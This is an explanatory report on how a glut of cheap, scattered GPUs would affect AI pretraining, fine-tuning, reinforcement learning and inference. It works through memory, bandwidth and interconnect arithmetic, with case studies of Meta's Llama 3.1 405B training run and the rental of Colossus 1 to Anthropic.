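# What cheap, scattered GPUs can and cannot do: pretraining, fine-tuning and inference after an AI compute glut

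## The main kinds of AI work and what each asks of hardware

Companies train and run large AI models on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that the five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025. If demand for AI were too low to use all this new capacity, there would be a glut, with more GPUs on offer than customers want at the going price, and rents and resale prices would drop. Many of those GPUs would probably be fragmented compute, in lots of a few dozen or a few thousand, spread over many sites and owners and connected only by ordinary network links. Which AI capabilities would then become available to people who lack them today?

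A glut is possible but not certain, because demand may absorb all the computing capacity under construction. GPU rents rose for most of 2026, then began to fall in mid-October for one recent NVIDIA model and in early November for two others, according to figures from the price tracker Ornn in a post by SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. In late November Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, said that groups of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026).

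Some AI jobs need thousands of GPUs in one building, exchanging data many times a second, while others need only a single server.

### GPUs, weights, tokens and gradients

An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, very quickly, while a GPU does thousands at once. GPUs suit language models because training and running them consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers.

A model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns input into output. Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, has 8 billion weights and takes up 16 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per weight. Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. The training text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per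 word.

In training, the model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the actual next token. The software then works backwards through the model to compute how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would move the error. The list of these values is called the gradient. It has one entry per weight, so at two bytes per entry, the gradient of Llama 3 8B is also 16 GB. Much of the difficulty of training on scattered machines comes from moving lists of this size between them.

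### Five kinds of work

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. For each batch of text in turn, the software runs the text forward through the model to get predictions, runs backward to get the gradient, and adjusts the weights. To go faster, developers split each batch among many groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. In the standard method, the copies must average their gradients after every batch to avoid drifting apart (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*).

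Fine-tuning repeats the steps of pretraining on an existing model, with far fewer examples. It takes much less computation but no less memory, because training has to store more than the model's weights. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also lists the gradient, two running averages that the usual optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights) keeps for each weight, and the intermediate results of the calculation. At two bytes per number, the weights, gradient and two averages for Llama 3 8B take 64 GB, compared with 16 GB just to hold the model for use. Developers often keep the averages at higher precision, which takes more memory still.

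Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The hardware runs two separate jobs, first generating many answers with the teacher and then fine-tuning the student on them. These jobs can run months apart and on different continents, because only a text file has to pass between them.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by practising. Besta and colleagues describe a loop with three stages: the model generates several candidate answers to each problem, a scorer rates them, and training shifts the weights towards the better ones. The scorer may be a program that checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code, or it may be another model. Generating the answers usually takes most of the computation. Each answer has to be produced one token at a time, but separate answers are independent and can run on separate machines. Kryś and colleagues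 estimate that RL can easily involve 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, compared with one in pretraining. They argue that machines which only generate answers need to send back only text and scores, so ordinary internet connections are enough. That is slightly too optimistic, because these machines also need updated weights as the model changes. How often they need them depends on how outdated a copy the training method can tolerate.

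Inference means running a finished model to produce output. It has two phases, which place quite different demands on hardware. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, then generates its answer one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text for each new token, it stores a record of that text, called the KV cache, which grows with every token.

### How much arithmetic a job takes

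Two rules of thumb, both from Kaplan and colleagues, cover most of what follows. Write N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens:

- Training takes about 6ND operations in total.
- Running takes about 2N operations per token.

The 2 is there because each weight takes two operations, multiplying an input and adding the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, explains that this is because the backward pass computes gradients for each layer's inputs as well as its weights. Training therefore takes 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token.

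Both rules leave out attention, the part of a model that compares each token with earlier ones and needs more computation per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts were no longer than 1,024 tokens. By their formula, attention in a model whose layers are 4,096 numbers wide would take as much computation as everything else at around 49,000 tokens, and AI agents now routinely reach that length. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, and N in both rules counts only those weights.

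Training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. An H100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU of 2022, has a rated speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. If it runs at 40% of that speed during training, the job needs about 505,000 GPU-hours, which is 58 years on one GPU or three weeks on a thousand, if the thousand can work together. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens needs 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which takes one GPU under three and a half hours. Generating a 500-token answer needs 8 trillion operations, which takes a fiftieth of a second at the same speed.

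In practice, a single H100 takes more than two seconds to produce that answer. Arithmetic is only one of four things that can limit a GPU's speed.

### Four limits

The table gives rated figures for five NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. Most of the figures come from Patel and Singh, and Rubin's come from NVIDIA. The speeds are for 16-bit numbers, and the last column divides speed by memory bandwidth.

| GPU | Operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read |
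|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 156 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 trillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 296 |
| H200 | 990 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 206 |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 281 |
| Rubin | 4,000 trillion | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 208 |

**Operations per second** matter most in pretraining because it requires so many operations. A chip's rated speed is its maximum, and how close it gets depends on software. Patel and Singh cite independent tests in which AMD's MI300X, rated at 1,307 trillion operations per second, reached about 620 trillion and was slower than the H100.

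**Memory size** decides whether a job can start at all. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026), of Google, note that it determines the smallest group of machines that can hold a model. Llama 3 70B has 140 GB of weights, so it needs at least two H100s. A single conversation of 128,000 tokens adds a 43 GB KV cache, so two are no longer enough. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each number with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the same model shrinks to 35 GB and fits on one GPU. Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory relative to the computation they do. Mixtral 8×7B uses 12.9 billion weights for each token but has to keep all 46.7 billion in memory.

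**Memory bandwidth** is the speed at which a GPU can read its own memory, and it explains the slow answer above. To write one token, the GPU must read every weight it uses. Reading 16 GB of weights at 3.35 terabytes per second takes nearly 5 milliseconds, which limits an H100 to about 210 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. Each two-byte weight needs only two operations, so the GPU does about one operation per byte read. An H100 could do 296 in the time it takes to read one byte, so nearly all of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

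The remedy is to serve many users together, so that the GPU reads the weights once for all of them. By this rough count, a batch of a few hundred users is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. *SPAD* (2025), a study of chips for the two phases of inference, also found that large batches shift the limit from bandwidth towards arithmetic. The gain is limited because each user has a separate KV cache, which the GPU must also read at every step. Patel and Singh note that this part of the work remains limited by bandwidth at any batch size. Reading the prompt is usually limited by arithmetic, because the GPU processes many tokens each time it reads the weights. *SPAD* lists very short prompts, of about 64 tokens, and very long ones as exceptions.

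An A100 has less than a third of the H100's arithmetic speed, but 60% of its memory bandwidth and just as much memory. Older GPUs therefore fall less far behind newer ones at generating text than at training.

**Interconnect**, the links that carry data between GPUs, matters as soon as a job outgrows one of them. How much it matters depends on how developers divide the work. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* sets out four ways:

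- Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and its own text. The copies exchange gradients once per batch.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. Data passes on wherever one run ends and the next begins.
- Tensor parallelism cuts individual layers into pieces. The GPUs must combine results after every one or two matrix multiplications, which makes this the most talkative method by far.
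- Expert parallelism, for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different GPUs. Data goes out to the experts and back within each block of layers.

Large training runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B, an earlier open model, was trained on 4,096 GPUs holding 64 copies of the model, each divided into 8 pipeline stages, with each stage split across 8 GPUs.

### How fast the links are

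Links between GPUs get much slower with distance. For an eight-GPU B200 server, NVIDIA lists a total of 14.4 terabytes per second for NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside the server. That is 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions. To reach other servers, the server has one network card per GPU, each running at up to 400 gigabits per second. Internet speeds vary widely, but 1 gigabit per second is a reasonable round number for a good fibre line, which a whole site may have to share.

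| Link | Speed in one direction | Time to send a 16 GB gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs in one server | 900 GB/s | 0.02 seconds |
| Between servers in one building | 50 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| Over the internet, at 1 gigabit per second | 0.125 GB/s | about 2 minutes |

Newer equipment raises the speeds in the first two rows. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives 800 gigabits per second for the network card in the GB300 generation, twice the speed of the B200 server's. NVIDIA's Rubin racks extend the fast links used inside servers to 72 GPUs, at 3 terabytes per second per GPU. This equipment doesn't change the third row, so the gap between a good cluster and a set of scattered lots of GPUs has been widening.

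Kryś and colleagues give an example of how the third row affects pretraining. Suppose a batch takes 4 seconds to compute and the copies need 60 seconds to synchronise over the internet. If they synchronise after every batch, the GPUs compute for only 4 of every 64 seconds, or 6.25% of the time. Cheaper GPUs would not solve this, because the buyer would still be paying for idle hardware. If the copies could synchronise only once every 500 batches, the GPUs would compute more than 97% of the time. Low-communication methods, like those used to pretrain Covenant-72B over the internet, aim for savings of that order.

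Delay matters as well as volume. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre, and extra bandwidth does not shorten that. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so if tensor parallelism needs two exchanges per layer, each token requires 160 exchanges. At 9 microseconds each, Epoch AI's figure for links inside a cluster, they add 1.4 milliseconds per token. Across 1,000 kilometres they would add 0.8 seconds per token. Ma and Patterson also note that inference sends small messages often, which makes delay more important than bandwidth. Splitting individual layers is therefore a method for GPUs that sit side by side, and a group of GPUs with too little memory for one copy of a model cannot easily make up the shortfall with GPUs in another city.

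Scattered GPUs can still be useful for large models, because two servers that each hold a complete copy of the model can answer different users without exchanging data.

The table below shows what to expect from each kind of work, given the four limits. These expectations come from arithmetic and specifications. The nine cases that follow test them, beginning with the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs.

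| Kind of work | Limit that usually binds | How often GPUs must exchange data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Operations per second, and the interconnect that lets many GPUs pool them | Many times per batch within one copy of the model; once per batch between copies, or far less with low-communication methods |
| Fine-tuning | Memory size | As in pretraining, but often within a single server |
| Distillation | Memory bandwidth for the teacher, memory size for the student | Never between teacher and student, apart from a file of text; within the student, as in fine-tuning |
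| Reinforcement learning | Memory bandwidth, while the model writes answers | Answers and scores go back as they finish; new weights go out every round or every few rounds |
| Inference: reading the prompt | Operations per second | At least once per layer where GPUs share layers of one copy; never between copies |
| Inference: writing the answer | Memory size for the smallest workable machine, memory bandwidth for its speed | The same, repeated for every token |

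## Llama 3.1 405B: why a frontier pretraining run used one large cluster

In 2024 Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 H100s in a single data-centre building. Developers have since trained stronger models, but few have published so much about how a run of this size works. The main account is the Llama team's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta divided the work among its GPUs.

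Training took 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total Meta reports. With 16,384 GPUs running, each did about 400 trillion operations per second, which Meta calculates as 41% of its rated speed. At that pace, the job would take 26 million GPU-hours, which is 67 days on the full cluster or three years on a thousand H100s. The real run took longer than 67 days because Meta started with fewer GPUs and added more later.

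Three years is too long in practice. Epoch AI notes that training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and software go out of date. Finishing in six months would take about 6,000 H100s, or about 2,600 B200s running at the same share of their rated speed. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) quotes a rent of about $3.50 per hour for an H100 in September 2024. At that rate the GPU time would cost $92 million, and at $1 per hour it would cost $26 million.

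A glut could therefore make a run like this much cheaper for anyone who can rent a few thousand GPUs in one cluster. It would help much less if the same number of GPUs were spread across many places, because of how the GPUs have to share the work.

### Dividing one model among 16,384 GPUs

Llama 3.1 405B is too large to train by the simplest method, which is to give every GPU its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. The weights alone take up 810 GB at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. The gradient and the optimizer's two running averages bring the total to 3.2 TB, which requires 41 H100s even without counting the memory needed to process text.

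Each batch also contained fewer texts than the cluster had GPUs. For most of the run, a batch was 16 million tokens, split into 2,048 texts of 8,192 tokens each. With 16,384 GPUs, there were eight GPUs for every text. Meta could have used bigger batches, but only up to a point. The gradient is an estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the weights, and once a batch is large enough to give a good estimate, more text adds little. The critical batch size is the size at which these returns start to fall off quickly.

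Meta therefore split the work in three ways. Eight GPUs shared each layer, 16 of these groups together held one full copy of the model, and 128 such copies divided each batch, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs.

**Tensor parallelism** splits individual layers. Most of a layer consists of a few large grids of weights. Meta cut each grid into eight pieces and put one on each GPU in a server. All eight GPUs process the same text with their own pieces, then combine their partial results so that the next multiplication can start. According to Chu and colleagues, the GPUs combine results four times in every layer and cannot do other work in the meantime.

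A rough calculation shows why all eight GPUs have to be in the same server. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token by 16,384 numbers, so the intermediate results for one text take up 268 MB. In each exchange, a GPU needs the seven-eighths it does not already have, or 235 MB. The network between Meta's servers carries 50 GB per second for each GPU, so the four exchanges would take 19 milliseconds per layer on the forward pass, while the computation takes about 16. The GPUs would spend more than half their time waiting. NVLink is about nine times as fast on an H100 and cuts the 19 milliseconds to about 2. Even then, the exchanges slow training. In small experiments on about 2,000 GPUs, Meta gained roughly 10% in speed by splitting layers four ways instead of eight, which takes more memory per GPU.

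**Pipeline parallelism** splits up the model's 126 layers. Meta spread them over 16 servers, with about eight layers on each. A text passes from server to server on the forward pass, and gradients come back through the same servers in reverse order. Each transfer between servers moves the same 268 MB, but it takes less than a millisecond because the server's eight network cards share it.

The drawback is idle time. When a batch begins, the last server has nothing to do until the first text has passed through the other 15, and at the end of the batch the servers fall idle again one after another. Chu and colleagues give the idle time, as a fraction of computing time, as

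(p − 1) / (m × v)

where p is the number of servers in the pipeline, m is the number of texts that go through it per batch, and v is the number of separate runs of layers on each server. Each replica got 16 texts per batch. With one run of layers per server, the idle time would be 15/16, or almost as long as the computing time. Meta instead dealt the layers out in rotation, so that a text goes round the servers several times and each server gets its first work sooner. With eight runs of one layer each, the formula gives 12%, which is the figure Chu and colleagues report for 16 texts. With 32 texts per replica, the idle time was 5%.

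The pipeline also influenced the model's design. Meta had planned 128 layers but removed one from the first server, which also had to convert tokens into numbers, and one from the last, which also had to convert numbers back into predictions.

**Data parallelism** splits the batch among the 128 replicas. Each replica occupies 128 GPUs in 16 servers and computes a gradient from its own 16 texts. The replicas then add up their gradients and all apply the same update. To save memory, Meta divided up the updating too. Each GPU adds up the gradients for a small share of the weights, adjusts those weights and sends the new values to the others. This happens once per batch, and much of it can run while the GPUs compute.

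| Method | What it divides | What the GPUs send | How often | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Each layer, among 8 GPUs | Partial results for the text in progress | Four times per layer | NVLink, inside one server |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers, among 16 servers | Finished results from one run of layers | At every handover between servers | Network between servers |
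| Data parallelism | The batch, among 128 replicas | Gradients, then updated weights | Once per batch | Network between servers, including its slower top level |

In Meta's network, servers could communicate at full speed within pods of 3,072 GPUs, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity. Each pod had room for 24 complete replicas of the model, so only the data-parallel traffic had to travel between pods.

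Chu and colleagues considered an alternative to the pipeline, in which Meta would store the weights across many servers and each GPU would fetch them as needed. The GPUs would have spent much of their time waiting for weights. With one text of 8,192 tokens to process, a GPU does 8,192 operations for each byte of weights it receives, but an H100 can do about 19,800 operations in the time its network card takes to deliver that byte.

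For about the last 800 billion tokens, Meta trained the model on texts of up to 131,072 tokens and added a fourth method, context parallelism, which splits a single text among 16 groups of GPUs. Speed fell to 380 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 38% of the rated maximum.

### The gradient exchange over an ordinary line

Training on a batch of 16 million tokens takes 6 × 405 billion × 16 million = 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs, each performing 400 trillion operations per second, finishes it in about 6 seconds. The whole run took more than a million of these steps.

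Suppose a glut put the same number of H100s on the market in 128 lots of 128, each in a different city with an internet connection of 100 megabits per second. This split is favourable because each lot can hold a full replica of the model, so the tensor and pipeline traffic stays inside the lot and only the gradients have to cross the internet.

At two bytes per entry, the gradient is 810 GB. Replicas usually add up their gradients in two rounds. First they send one another pieces of their gradients, and each replica adds up the pieces it is responsible for. Then each replica sends its sums to all the others. In each round, every lot uploads about 810 GB and downloads about as much. At 100 megabits per second, a round takes 18 hours and the whole exchange takes 36. The GPUs would then compute for 6 seconds before the next exchange. At that rate, the full run would take about 4,500 years.

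Meta's actual exchange was larger because its engineers found they needed four bytes per entry to add up gradients accurately. Sending the gradients at four bytes per entry and the new weights at two would take 54 hours.

On a faster line of 1 gigabit per second, the two-byte exchange would still take 3.6 hours. Each lot would need about 2.2 terabits per second to complete it in the 6 seconds that a step takes. Inside Meta's building, the 128 network cards of one replica together carry 6.4 terabytes per second, which would complete the exchange in a quarter of a second. Even at the reduced capacity between pods, it would take less than 2 seconds.

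Lower rents would not help the buyer of the 128 lots, because their GPUs would sit idle more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who could rent a whole cluster would save money if cluster rents fell too.

The calculation assumes that the replicas exchange complete gradients after every batch. Low-communication training avoids this, and Covenant-72B shows how far that approach can go. The other option is a faster link. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a business internet line of 10 gigabits per second could send gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million weights, so companies that train across several sites use dedicated fibre.

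### Why one failed GPU stops the run

Over a 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions to the run. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

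The individual GPUs were fairly reliable. The run had 419 interruptions in 54 days across 16,384 GPUs, or one per GPU every 5.8 years. But a failure in any one of them could halt all the rest. Each GPU holds a piece of the model that no other GPU in its replica has, so when it fails, its replica can no longer process text. The other 127 replicas finish their own texts and then wait for a gradient that never arrives. They cannot continue without it because standard communication software fixes the list of participants when the job starts. Meta had to replace the faulty machine, reconnect all the GPUs and go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's data, losing any work done since.

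Frequent checkpoints limit the work lost in a failure, but they need fast storage. Meta's storage system for the run had 7,500 servers holding 240 petabytes, and could sustain 2 terabytes per second. Automation handled nearly all the failures, which required significant work from staff only three times in the 54 days. More than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. A new actor renting 6,000 GPUs would need similar software and storage, or would have to pay a cloud company that has them.

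A slow GPU causes a milder form of the same problem, because the others wait for it at every exchange. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that one straggler can slow down thousands of GPUs, and that midday heat changed the speed of the run by 1–2%. A buyer who combined several GPU models from different bankrupt owners would have to divide the work unevenly, or they would all run at the pace of the slowest. Power was also a difficulty, because the building's demand could suddenly change by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs paused or resumed together.

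Failures take up a larger share of training time as clusters grow. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs achieved 95–97% effective training time. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%.

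Part of the delay comes from reconnecting the GPUs, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. It took this long even after Meta's communication library had made start-up as much as 11 times faster at 96,000 GPUs, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025).

Salpekar and colleagues propose restarting only the replica that contains the failed GPU, while the others keep training with slightly smaller batches. When the repaired replica is ready, it copies the current weights from healthy GPUs while they work on the next batch. It contributes a gradient of zero for that batch, then applies the shared update, which gives it the same weights as the others. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise effective training time to 80%. The evidence that the method does not harm the model is weaker, because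 it comes from experiments on 256 GPUs.

Small clusters mostly avoid this problem. At the failure rate of the Llama run, a cluster of 2,000 GPUs would have about one unexpected interruption a day, and a cluster of 128 would have about one every two weeks. But some faults are hard to find in a cluster of any size. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from hardware that produced wrong numbers without crashing. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, and some investigations took several days. Anyone buying used GPUs in bulk would want to test for such faults before starting a long run.

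### How large a run a good network can support

Exchanging data took only a modest part of the Llama run's time. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, the speed of each fell only from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second, so the total rose by a factor of 1.86. Even in a well-built cluster, though, adding GPUs must stop being worthwhile at some size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a model to estimate that size.

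The model estimates what a training run of a given size would involve. It assumes 20 training tokens per weight, a widely used rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation, and uses other rules of thumb for the number of layers and the batch size. A program then tries the possible ways of dividing the work, counts the time spent moving data inside and between GPUs, and looks for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The limit is the point where GPUs fall below 80% of the speed a single GPU can sustain on its own.

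For H100 servers on InfiniBand, a standard type of cluster network, that point comes at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, or 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. The lower figure is about 500 times the size of the Llama run. At Meta's speed per GPU, a run that large would take more than 6 million H100s.

The size of a training run that can finish in a fixed time is limited, because the computation grows faster than the number of ways to divide it efficiently among GPUs. At 20 tokens per weight, doubling the number of weights also doubles the number of tokens, which quadruples the computation. If the batch size hardly grows, the run needs nearly twice as many steps in the same three months, so each step has to finish in about half the time. That is only possible if the calculations are split into smaller pieces across more GPUs. Smaller pieces are less efficient because multiplying two d × d matrices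 takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth and the data movement only to a quarter. As the pieces shrink, the GPUs eventually spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them.

In this model, the older A100 has a limit of 3 × 10²⁸ operations, slightly higher than the H100's, because the H100 improved more in arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth and network speed.

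Past the limit, a developer can still train larger models by accepting lower efficiency, until delay makes it impossible. Epoch AI's version of the argument is short. A model with N weights needs 20N tokens, and so 20N/B steps if each batch has B tokens. In each step, the data must pass forward and backward through L layers, with two multiplications per layer each way. If each multiplication involves a delay of at least τ, a step cannot take less than 4Lτ. To finish in time t, therefore,

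N ≤ (t × B) / (80 × L × τ)

A model with 120 layers, trained for three months with batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds, can have at most about 400 trillion weights, which corresponds to 2 × 10³¹ operations. Adding more GPUs cannot raise this limit.

If the GPUs that shared each layer were 1,000 kilometres apart, the delay would be 5 milliseconds instead of 9 microseconds. Because computation grows with the square of N, the maximum under the same formula would fall by a factor of about 300,000, to roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than twice the size of the Llama run, even with unlimited bandwidth. Limited bandwidth would lower the maximum further. In the simplified formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive for the 80% limit, the largest efficient run varies with the fourth power of the bandwidth between servers, so halving the bandwidth reduces the largest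 run to a sixteenth of its size.

Several things would move the limit:

- **Better hardware.** If every GPU could reach every other at NVLink speed, the limit for ordinary models would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ operations. Cutting all delays by a factor of ten would raise it to only 1 × 10²⁹. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹, though the authors doubt that this is realistic.
- **Models with fewer, wider layers.** GPUs can share the work within a layer, but the layers themselves have to run in order. Little published research shows how much quality a shallower model loses.
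- **Larger batches.** These allow more replicas and fewer steps, and they matter most.

The uncertainty about batches is very large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a formula for how much one step can reduce the model's error:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

Here b is the batch size, ΔL_max is the gain from an infinitely large batch, and b_noise has to be measured. When b equals b_noise, a step achieves half the maximum gain. Doubling the batch from there doubles the computation but raises the gain only to two-thirds of the maximum. As a model improves, b_noise increases, so larger models can use larger batches. Meta raised its batch size from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens during training.

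The figure of 2 × 10²⁸ depends on how fast the useful batch size grows with the size of the run, which is poorly known. It assumes that batch size grows with the sixth root of the computation, so a run 64 times as large can use batches only twice as big. Epoch AI gets 3 × 10³⁰ using a faster rate that other researchers measured in 2024. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get 3 × 10³³, more than 100,000 times the first figure, using a still faster rate published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but they consider this result rather optimistic. Later evidence favours the larger batches. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, and extrapolates from a 2025 study to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a very large future run.

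The model leaves out failures, which makes its result too high, but its cautious assumption about batches probably lowers the result by more, so 2 × 10²⁸ should be a low estimate for clusters with good networks. We can infer little from it about replicas that exchange gradients only occasionally, because the model assumes that every replica exchanges them at every step.

### The largest sites in 2026

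The largest sites are still well below that limit. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, at 100,000. By late May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus site, at about 760,000, and Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months. It projects that several sites will reach around a million in the second half of 2026. At the Llama run's speed per GPU, a million H100s would do about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, about a sixth of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit.

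The order is different when sites are ranked by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

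The owner of a site this size can divide it among many jobs and customers, so the whole site may not work on one training run. The site also spans several buildings, which Salpekar and colleagues call inevitable for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. They write that a message between two of Meta's buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Their design therefore keeps each replica inside one building and sends only gradients between buildings. The hypothetical buyer of 128 scattered lots would divide the work in the same way, but without the network that Meta built to connect its buildings.

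## Colossus 1: a data centre its owner could not use for training and rented out

Elon Musk's AI company xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days to train its Grok models. In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis called it the largest cluster fully operating as a single system, excluding Google's (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI early in 2026 and agreed in May to rent the whole site to Anthropic, a competitor.

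*SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网, 2026) retells a June Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter explained why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data-centre campuses working together, but the other two were more than 10 miles from Colossus 1, and data took too long to travel between the sites. Ageing network equipment made the delays worse, and Colossus 1 also had a mixture of chip generations. SpaceX concluded that it would gain more by renting out the site than by fixing these problems.

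### Why the three campuses did not work as one

Distance alone probably did not cause the trouble. A signal crosses 10 miles of fibre in about 0.08 milliseconds, nine times the delay inside a good cluster. That is too long for GPUs that share a layer, but it would hardly matter for replicas that exchange gradients every few seconds.

The capacity of the links is a more likely cause. If two campuses trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and each added up its own gradients first, they would need to send only one 810 GB sum in each direction per batch. Sending it in 6 seconds, the time Meta's cluster took to process a batch, requires about 1.1 terabits per second, roughly the capacity of three GPUs' network connections in that cluster, at 400 gigabits per second each. A larger model or a faster cluster would need more. A company of SpaceX's size could buy such links, which fits Bloomberg's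 account that SpaceX weighed the cost of repairs against the rent.

The mixture of chips is a separate problem. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted roughly 200,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper-generation GPUs (H100s and H200s) and about 30,000 newer Blackwell GPUs in GB200 systems. Bloomberg's sources also mentioned some older chips. Colossus 2 and 3 use Blackwell chips more uniformly.

If every GPU got an equal share of each batch, the fast GPUs would have to wait for the slow ones. A Blackwell B200 has more than twice the rated speed of a Hopper GPU, so it would sit idle more than half the time. This would waste only about 14% of Colossus 1's total capacity, because most of its chips are Hopper. The loss would grow once SpaceX added two campuses full of Blackwell GPUs. Developers can avoid it by giving slower GPUs less work, or by letting groups of GPUs train at their own pace, as in Decoupled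 DiLoCo.

Musk has given a simpler reason for the deal. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a post in which he wrote that the company "had already moved training to Colossus 2". Both accounts can be true. They imply only that SpaceX had a better site for training and could not easily combine the two sites, so Colossus 1 may still have been capable of training by itself.

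### What Anthropic rented

Anthropic announced that it would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs within the month. It planned to use them to improve capacity for subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, its paid plans for individuals. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same purpose on stage. The company doubled some of those subscribers' usage limits that day.

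Anthropic probably used Colossus 1 mainly for inference, since serving subscribers is inference. But it did not say that it would run only inference there. It trains and runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and could have moved other work to Colossus 1 to free GPUs elsewhere for subscribers. In a press release reproduced in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*, SpaceX's AI division described the site as suitable for training, fine-tuning and inference.

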